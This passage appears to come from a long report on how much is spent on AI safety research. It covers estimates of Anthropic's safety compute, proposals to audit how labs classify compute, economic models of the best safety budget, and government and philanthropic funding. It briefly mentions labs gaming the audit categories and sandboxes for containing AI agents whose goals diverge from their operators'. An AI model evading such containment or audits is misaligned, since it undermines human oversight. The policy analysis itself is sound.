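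The 6% figure comes from Anthropic, and the figure of 40 people comes from McAleese. The other numbers are guesses. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its safety research is about catastrophes. The estimate of 400 people assumes that Glass.ai's count was far too low and that all the recent transfers belong in the total.

The wide estimate is more than six times the narrow one for the same company and year. If research uses only 30% of compute, the narrow estimate falls to $0.4 billion, and if it uses 70%, the wide estimate rises to $4.8 billion.

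The narrow estimate of safety spending, $0.6 billion, is 1.5% of the $40 billion spent on compute, while the wide estimate gives 10%. People can therefore choose the figure that suits their view of the labs. The narrow definition is more relevant to whether labs underprovide a public good, because it excludes misuse filters, which are partly a product feature, and work that also raises capability, much of which customers will pay for. But it also excludes some spending that protects the public, such as the part of the filters that stops people getting help with weapons.

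The narrow estimate also implies that each of the 40 researchers uses about $15 million worth of computing a year, which is surprisingly high for a field that supposedly relies more on people than on chips. The most likely explanation is that the 6% includes the work of many more people than McAleese counted.

Staff costs make up at most a tenth of the total in either column, so headcount is a poor measure of how much money a lab spends on safety, though it may better indicate how much thought goes into it.

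Safety spending can also grow enormously while its share of research compute stays constant. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than even the narrow estimate of its current safety spending. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If safety still gets 6% of research compute, the safety budget and the budget for making models more capable will both grow at that rate.

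### Classifying and auditing compute

Anthropic suggested that other labs regularly publish similar figures, but acknowledged that no standard method exists. It plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor measurements like these. Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a standard method in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They mainly want to slow AI down by making labs move compute away from capability research, and to let outsiders check that the labs have done so.

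Under the proposal, a lab logs all the compute it uses in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). It classifies each entry as research and development, running models for customers, running them internally, or monitoring. The log records who ran the job, when, on which type of chip and with what data. It also includes transcripts, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping them. Entries for research jobs identify the agent that started the job, if there was one, and entries for internal jobs link to any research they launched, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its source.

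The lab next converts different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, and estimates how much of its hardware sat idle. A mixture of AI classifiers and human reviewers sorts the work. Anything with a positive effect on capability counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen give an example of what a lab might then disclose:

| Use of compute | Share |
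|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later help to train models | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capability | 4% |

The last row is 6% of all research and development in the example, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. But Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's. A project that mostly served safety and slightly improved capability would presumably count as safety in Anthropic's figure, but as capability under their rule. Anthropic's share would therefore probably be below 6% if measured their way.

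The lab would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, together with its method, its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capability category. It would pick these projects at random, giving those that use more compute a greater chance of selection. This is a reasonable check on relabelling, though someone would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If capability projects made up a tenth of the compute in that category, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them appeared among the 30, falling to 45% if they made up a fiftieth.

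A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards facing real liability to check the numbers more carefully themselves. The remaining risks they list are deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and companies adjusting their activities to fit the categories.

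They also concede that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about six percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect the slowdown in their example, where capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But the error would exceed the 4% of compute that the example lab spends on non-capability research, so the same audit could not reliably show whether a lab had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

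In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for use in slowing AI down. They think it is much worse to miss real capability work than to count harmless work as capability, and they treat anything that uses little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for that purpose, but a measure of safety effort needs nearly the opposite. Projects that use little compute may be among the most valuable, and a strict rule counts useful safety work as capability work.

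Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", so that labs can use their remaining compute to improve safety and serve customers. If these exemptions prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both. Without the safety exemption, the disclosures would no longer contain a separate figure for safety research. With both exemptions, a fix for a chatbot that invents bank fees could fall in the same non-capability category as a test for whether a model helps people make viruses. Measuring spending on catastrophic risk would require dividing that category further, a step neither proposal includes.

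Limiting capability research wouldn't necessarily shift resources to safety research either. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises to 51% during the slowdown, and this increase takes up about two thirds of the compute that capability work gives up. A profit-seeking lab would probably use its spare chips this way.

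## How much would be worth spending?

Anthropic's safety spending in 2026 could be $0.6 billion or $4 billion a year, depending on what counts as safety. Whether that is too little depends on how much people would pay to lower the risk of catastrophe and how much each dollar of research lowers it. Economists have a standard way to value a reduction in risk, but they can mostly only guess how large a reduction research produces.

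US agencies that write safety rules value a statistical life at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that figure to human extinction. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread that sum over the period by paying roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones, an economist at Stanford, also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

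The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk. A sensible budget also depends on how much spending can reduce that risk.

### Jones's model

One selfish person stands for everybody in the model. Out of an income $y$, the person spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest:

$$\max_x \; u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V.$$

The function $u$ measures the satisfaction from consumption, $\delta(x)$ is the chance that everyone dies at the end of a dangerous period, $V$ is the value of the life that would follow, and $\beta$ discounts it because it lies in the future. With income set to 1, $x$ is a share of GDP, and Jones's formula for the risk amounts to

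$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Tx}\right].$$

Spending can remove only a fraction $\varphi$ of the initial risk $\delta_0$. Over $T$ years, the person spends $Tx$ years' worth of GDP, and each year's worth of GDP spent removes a fraction $\xi$ of the remaining removable risk.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending, $\delta_0$ | 1% | 0–2% |
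| Share of the risk that money can remove, $\varphi$ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, $\xi$ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Length of the dangerous period, $T$ | 10 years | 5–20 years |

In the baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The share drops to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about a future generation as large as the present population. In 10 million simulations with random values from the ranges above, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs.

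The best budget was zero in a third of the runs. Jones derives a rough condition for this, based on the share of one year's GDP that the person would pay to remove all of the removable risk. The best budget is zero when that share times $\xi T$ is below 1. In the baseline, the share is about 60% and $\xi T$ is 5, so the product is 3. It would fall below 1 if the initial risk were cut to 0.1% or if spending were five times less effective.

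### Ten years of spending

The shares in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high given its own figures. Giving up 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs a person about $134,000. In return, their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life, so a selfish person would refuse.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but it sets only one year's cost against the value of a life. Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the initial risk by ten. Solving the equation both ways, with the other baseline values unchanged, gives these budgets:

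| Risk with no spending | Best share of GDP, formula as published | Best share if all ten years' costs count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost counted, Jones's headline result therefore needs a 10% risk. That figure is plausible, since a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers had a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the paper presents its result as holding even at a conservative 1%, and at that risk the baseline no longer justifies any spending.

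The baseline also assumes that reducing risk is very expensive. Jones says in slides from August 2025 that spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For the US, that means spending about $30 trillion to halve the removable risk. People who want more money for safety research usually think it reduces risk far more per dollar.

Suppose instead that spending $1 trillion halves the removable risk. With a 1% initial risk and all ten years' costs counted, the best budget is about 1.2% of GDP, or $360 billion a year. The best budget falls to $70 billion a year if halving the risk takes $100 billion, and to about $4 billion a year if it takes $3.5 billion, as in the illustrative lab model. If halving the risk takes more than about $13 trillion, the best budget is zero.

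In Jones's simulations, even the most effective research needs about $4.5 trillion to halve the removable risk, so the 8.1% average excludes cases in which a few hundred billion dollars would greatly reduce it. His more modest claim in the August slides is better supported. He calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. At a 1% risk, spending at least that much each year is worthwhile if halving the removable risk costs between about $0.2 trillion and $11 trillion. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

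### What a sceptic should pay

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can reach a small budget with the same equation. At a risk of 0.1%, the answer is zero unless research is quite cheap. But if $100 billion would halve the removable risk, even this sceptic should want to spend about $37 billion a year. To justify spending nothing, the sceptic also has to doubt that research works. People who hold both doubts have a consistent case against a large budget.

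Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that if the probability of doom is about 1%, a low estimate associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society would still pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. They call the underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment would make a good outcome certain. It also assumes growth of 30% a year once transformative AI arrives, so there is a great deal to lose. The 10% is a maximum price for complete safety, and it can't serve as a research budget because nobody offers complete safety.

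Another sceptical argument is that the risk is real but doesn't need its own funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a formal version, in which AI endangers humanity only through human frailty and we already have other reasons to reduce that frailty, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper calls the final step open to debate. Having other reasons to reduce human frailty doesn't mean that anyone pays for the work.

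The probabilities are open to challenge. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the paper's boldness but lists several ways survey answers about extinction could mislead, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. Lashkari also quotes critics who say the survey's questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Jones's simulations spread the risk evenly between 0% and 2%, which covers some disagreement, but the probabilities are still guesses.

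Lashkari also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He puts US spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be many times the investment in AI, so most of it could hardly go to research. It would have to include output lost by slowing AI down, as the Covid figure did.

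### Whose lives count, and at what price?

The selfish person in Jones's model places no value on strangers' lives, but governments already spend money to save them. A later extension of the model divides income between consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. It estimates how much people value a stranger's life from the part of aid budgets spent on saving lives, and applies that value to the 8 billion people AI safety would protect. This raises the best budget for AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

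The 1.8% comes from a shortcut in Jones's paper. He multiplies the 1% risk by a life worth 180 years of consumption, and by 0.01, assuming that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. The shortcut also leaves out nine of the ten years' costs, so 1.8% should be nearer 0.2%, and the 4% probably shrinks in proportion. This correction doesn't undermine the idea behind the extension. A country that pays to save strangers abroad has a reason to count them when it decides how much to spend on preventing a global disaster. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of people in the far future.

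Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, called his central conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible" but questioned the dollar value he placed on saving a life. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compared it with what Americans pay to avoid an asteroid collision, another threat to everybody. She estimated that a programme costing about $3 billion had lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. Among 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million, which allows for someone aged 40 now having fewer years left when the danger arrives. With Chevalier's figure, even Jones's published formula gives a baseline budget of zero.

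As Chevalier suggests, people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's deaths. But spending on asteroid defence is a poor measure of what people want. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on it at all. Asteroid defence is also a global public good, and Chevalier notes that most countries contribute almost nothing to it. If governments underfund it for the same reasons they might underfund AI safety, we can't infer from its budget that the low figure is right.

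A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible cares about what saving a life costs, not the value US regulations place on it. A commenter on a forum post about Jones's paper objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, or 2,000 times less than $10 million. The $5,000 is a cost, whereas the $10 million is what people would pay to save a life. On Jones's baseline, spending $30 trillion lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which across 8 billion people saves 20 million lives on average, at $1.5 million each. If $100 billion achieved the same reduction, each life would cost $5,000 to save, the same as with GiveWell's charities. The donor's choice therefore depends on how much each dollar of research lowers the risk.

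### Thousands of times too little?

In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) interpreted Jones as recommending spending of 1–8% of US GDP a year. The post gave this as roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. It estimated that the whole world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and concluded that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

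That ratio is out of date, because much of its size came from a small denominator that has since grown. Anthropic alone spends about six times the post's world total on the narrow estimate. The $290 billion is less than 500 times Anthropic's spending on that estimate, and about 70 times on the wide one.

The comparison was also uneven when the post appeared, because Jones's budget covers anything that lowers the risk, including forgone output, whereas estimates of safety spending usually add up research budgets. OpenAI's two-week pause in training would count as spending under Jones's definition but would hardly appear in a total of grants and salaries.

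Even an accurate ratio would be a poor guide to the value of the next grant, which depends on the projects and people available now. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and observed that many people in the field think others in it are making the danger worse. The commenter feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. This is speculation, but Jones's formula excludes the possibility by assuming that more money never raises the risk.

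### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A lab's scarce resource is often computing power. Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* which other use a lab should cut to do more safety research. At "full speed", the lab in his model gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In that scenario, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that time.

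The danger in any month, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the lab's models and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. $h$ is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, and $k$ is the risk from each step up in capability. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before models reach dangerous levels, but it also adds months of exposure at each level.

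A regulator limits how much service customers can lose. At Gan's main setting, customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If the lab takes a constant amount of compute from customers, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work at the beginning lowers that chance to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger and the compute is worth less to customers then. The best such plan starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute.

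If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by about 49% in both cases, so the benefit in percentage points depends on the starting guess.

Customers lose something whether the extra safety compute comes from their share or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the day when the lab no longer needs that compute and can give it to customers. If customers could use all of it, they would have 95% of the lab's compute after the 18 months, and Gan finds that they would lose less if the extra safety compute came from their share now. If they could use no more than their present 45%, cutting capability research also makes sense. The answer changes at a later share of 63.5%.

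Which choice is cheaper also depends on how labs use compute today. If more than 64% goes to capability research, slowing that research is cheaper, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that slowing capability research is cheaper. But that 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

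The choice matters little at the main setting and a lot when customers give up more. These are the lowest chances of catastrophe Gan found with plans that vary the shares over time:

| Value customers give up | Only customers pay | Capability research may pay too, and customers can use the freed compute | Capability research may pay too, and customers can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
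| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Gan calls the numbers a conditional scenario, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%. The fall to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works well and can't be evidence for it. With a tenth of that productivity, all the extra safety compute should come from compute that would otherwise serve customers, even if customers could never use the compute freed from capability research.

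His results are also less reliable if safety research makes AI more capable. A regulator who fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works loses very little if the research doesn't add to capabilities. But if it might, and customers can use all the freed compute, fixing the shares without that knowledge can raise risk by up to 5.9 percentage points at the main setting.

The sums are small compared with Jones's trillions. A lab that spends $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would need to spend another $3.9 billion a year on safety to raise safety's share of that compute from 5% to 14.8%.

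## What do governments pay for?

States usually provide public goods because they can tax. A town council can tax every household that a sea wall protects, so nobody gets the wall for free, though people may still disagree about how high to build it.

No authority can tax countries in this way. Suppose a country would receive 4% of the world's benefit from safety research, which is slightly more than Britain's share of world output. If it acted alone and out of self-interest, it would turn down a project that costs $10 million and saves the world $100 million, because its own share of the savings would be only $4 million. It would fund only projects that return at least $25 to the world for every dollar spent.

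In the earlier worked example, the best research budget for the world was $26.5 billion. This country would spend only $10.4 billion. If a larger country received 25% of the benefit, it would spend $19.6 billion by itself, and the smaller country would then spend nothing.

The countries with the most to lose should therefore pay most of the cost. Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power might supply some safety while pursuing its own interests, for example by enforcing standards that suit it. They also warn that powers acting without coordination could make a race worse.

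Actual budgets don't follow this pattern. The United States has the larger economy and most of the frontier labs, yet it gives its AI testing centre about an eighth of what Britain gives its own, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Britain's institute and its partners

A column in Mint describes the UK's AI Security Institute as the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models. It reports £240 million in government funding in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million.

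The £240 million and the £66 million probably overlap. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million is part of £2 billion that ministers set aside for their AI action plan. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those years, the institute's £240 million comes to £60 million a year, so £66 million is plausible as the budget for a single year.

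The institute studies what advanced AI can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It also pays outside researchers. In March 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as misuse and failures in critical systems.

The institute's larger Alignment Project funds research into keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals as they become more capable, and keeping them transparent and responsive to human oversight. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, announced the project in July 2025 with over £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Manifund now puts it at over £27 million. Companies and foundations contributed an undisclosed part of this, so not all of it is public spending.

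Canada's AI Safety Institute also backs the Alignment Project, making it a small example of governments paying for safety research together. DSIT did not name the European Union among the backers at the launch. A pooled fund like this doesn't stop free riding, because countries that paid nothing can still use the published results, but it saves small contributors the trouble of finding and judging projects themselves.

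On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised British researchers computing access that it valued at $50 million a year for five years. They will get it through British cloud companies, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College.

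Nvidia values the computing at $50 million a year, more than half the institute's own budget, but providing it may cost Nvidia less. Researchers can't use the computing to pay salaries. Some of the work at the named groups also seems remote from catastrophic risk. For example, the Oxford group develops AI that learns and adapts alongside people, and the University College London group explores new open-source designs. Nvidia gains if people trust AI agents enough to use more of them, so part of the programme may be product safety work for the whole industry.

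Britain's spending is easier to understand if it brings the country a benefit that others can't share. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes a government that wants a leading role in evaluating AI and managing its risks. Such influence goes mainly to the country that pays, although everyone benefits from the lower risk.

### A small American budget

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

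The centre's reported $10 million a year is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre.

Politicians of both parties want to raise the centre's funding. In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and its Republican chairman wanted more, Roll Call (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). By November, another House bill proposed $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if either bill became law, Congress would still have to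 appropriate the money separately.

The budget is probably small because the government doubts the danger, doubts that this centre can reduce it, or expects the labs to deal with it. A general shortage of public money for AI doesn't explain it. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme over 500 times as large to speed up science with AI. Free riding on Britain doesn't explain it well either. In the worked example, a country with a quarter of the benefits would still want to spend billions after a smaller country had paid its part.

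### AI Forge

The United States also funds safety research through AI Forge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run with CAISI's help. The programme supports university teams working on interpretability, control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attack.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending with a version of Arrow's argument. National security needs AI that is reliable in life-or-death situations, but the research has no immediate commercial payoff, so companies underfund it. DARPA hopes that early public research will reduce the uncertainty enough for the labs to invest as well.

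The Department of War lists the programme at $40 million in *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age of Science*. Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, expects projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. The full $40 million would pay for 13 to 53 projects in that range. A year is long enough to test an existing idea but short for basic research.

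AI Forge is still nearly four times as large as the $10.9 million the NSF announced for safe AI systems in 2023, in partnership with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It also deals more directly with the most capable models, whereas several of the projects funded in 2023 concerned self-driving cars, robots and power systems.

It is less clear how much of the government-funded work is catastrophic-risk research, because the government is also a customer with unusual requirements. One of DARPA's research challenges is to build secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an AI agent can do. A sandbox that contains an agent whose goals have diverged from its operator's could protect everybody. DARPA also wants sandboxes to stop agents from leaking information between levels of secrecy, which mostly serves the agencies that handle secrets.

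DARPA also expects the research to help government and industry adopt AI faster, so Stafford and colleagues' warning about partial progress on safety and autonomous weapons applies here.

EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026) reports that the programme expects participants to share their intellectual property with one another, preferably through open-source licences. Without an open licence, a careless lab outside the programme couldn't use the findings.

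### Testing models and finding new methods

A test for whether a model can help someone make a virus answers a question about that model, and the next release may need a new test. A better way to monitor agents could work on many models for years. Both are useful, but a government that pays only for testing may learn about a danger that nobody knows how to remove. Public budgets don't divide neatly between the two, though their stated purposes allow a rough sorting:

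| Source of money | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £60 million a year | Testing and research |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million in total | Outside research |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total, partly private | Outside research |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million a year | Testing, standards and some research |
| AI Forge | $40 million in total | University research |

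The three funds for outside research total roughly $80 million, about one year of the British institute's budget. The narrow estimate of Anthropic's safety spending is $0.6 billion a year, more than seven times as much as the three funds combined. The comparison is rough because the funds may take several years to spend their money, and most of Anthropic's estimated total is for computing.

Whether testing produces a public good depends on what happens to the results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems were no longer public, the Associated Press reported. An unpublished test can still make people safer if it leads a lab to fix or withhold a model. But customers can't use it to choose a safer product, and other researchers can't check it or build on it.

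### Why Chinese safety work depends on the state

China has hardly any independent funding for AI safety. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes this to the rules on charity more than to a lack of concern or wealth. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in the country, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable research field.

China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors therefore tend to choose causes that the state already approves of. Health and education received 62% of donations in 2023, and scientific research about 10%. Total giving in China was about $21 billion, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies supplied 77% of the Chinese total.

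Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law that share came to be from Chinese sources instead.

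The work therefore happens mostly in state-backed institutions and universities. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The rest come from many institutions, but the number of papers is a poor guide to how much money or time went into them.

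Shanghai AI Lab also builds its own models, and safety is only one function of the other large state bodies. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already work at places such as Tsinghua University, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Adding up the Chinese government's spending on safety would therefore be even harder than adding up a Western lab's.

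ChinaTalk argues that this system makes it hard for a young researcher to spend years on an idea that officials don't yet consider important. Other countries lose out too, because a good safety method would also work in their models. But a state that takes the problem seriously can get large institutions working on it quickly, without waiting for a wealthy donor to become interested.

### The case against relying on governments

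Britain's institute has built a larger technical safety team than McAleese counted at any lab, even though governments have a reputation for hiring slowly and paying less than industry. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten people and no computing. Governments can also pay universities to do the work, but those universities compete with the labs for the same researchers.

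Political interference currently looks like the bigger problem, at least in the United States. In April 2026, CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

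Researchers who depend on grants face similar uncertainty. Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that the administration has ended or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not match its priorities. One Yale biologist learned in January that his grant programme was ending, then won money from the Genesis Mission because his laboratory already used AI. A safety researcher could lose funding just as abruptly, which makes it hard to start a project that needs five years of groundwork.

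Politics can also increase a budget. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It is unclear how the new majority will respond. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Safety research may therefore have to compete for a share of a smaller total.

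Public researchers also depend on the labs they are supposed to check. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre. AI Forge relies on frontier labs for computing and models. The Associated Press contrasts this dependence with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and set national standards. Those researchers can test a car without the manufacturer's help because they can buy one, whereas only a lab can provide access to a model it hasn't released.

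A lab that can withdraw an evaluator's access to its models has some power over what the evaluator asks and publishes. More public money wouldn't remove this power, though computing resources that researchers control would let them do more work on openly available models. A legislature could require labs to give evaluators access to unreleased models, which no private funder can do.

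## What do philanthropists pay for, and how independent is their money?

Private donors can pay for work that no customer wants and no legislature has approved. In AI safety, most philanthropic money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which granted about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund. That is over four times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Why anyone gives to a public good

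Economists point to two motives for giving money to lower a risk, even though people who give nothing benefit too. An altruistic donor wants the risk lowered, whoever pays for it. Other donors also get pleasure from giving, which economists call "warm glow", and they can't get that from someone else's gift.

A donor with enough money who counts strangers' losses in full would want safety research to continue until the last dollar did only as much good as it would in its best other use. If that other use is a charity that brings people $10 of benefit per dollar, the donor would want total research spending to reach $15.0 billion, where the last dollar saves $10. The lab in the earlier worked example stopped at $3.5 billion. The donor would stop there too if the charity brought $100 of benefit per dollar.

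A donor's motive also affects how much a new contribution from someone else adds to the total. Suppose an altruist thinks a field needs $500 million a year, and gives $200 million because others already give $300 million. If a government then adds $100 million, the altruist can cut the gift by about that much and spend the money elsewhere, so the field gains almost nothing. Economists call this crowding out. A donor who gives purely for the warm glow would keep giving $200 million, and the field would have $600 million. Most donors probably fall between the two.

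Gifts can also displace the labs' own spending. The four labs in the earlier example stop funding research once total spending reaches $3.5 billion, whoever pays for it. If donors fund $1 billion of the same research, the labs spend only $2.5 billion and the risk doesn't change. Donors would have to pay for all $3.5 billion before any further gifts reduced the risk. They can avoid displacing lab spending by funding work that the labs wouldn't do, or that is worth more when outsiders do it, such as checking a lab's safety claims.

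Some donors set conditions to discourage free riding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million to a new grantmaking platform called Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders put in $10 million. The condition gives donors who might otherwise have relied on Tallinn's money a reason to contribute.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund compiled these figures in November 2026, mostly from public information, and calls many of them best guesses:

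| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Estimate from partly announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
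| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| **Total** | **$544 million** | **About $1.8 billion** | |

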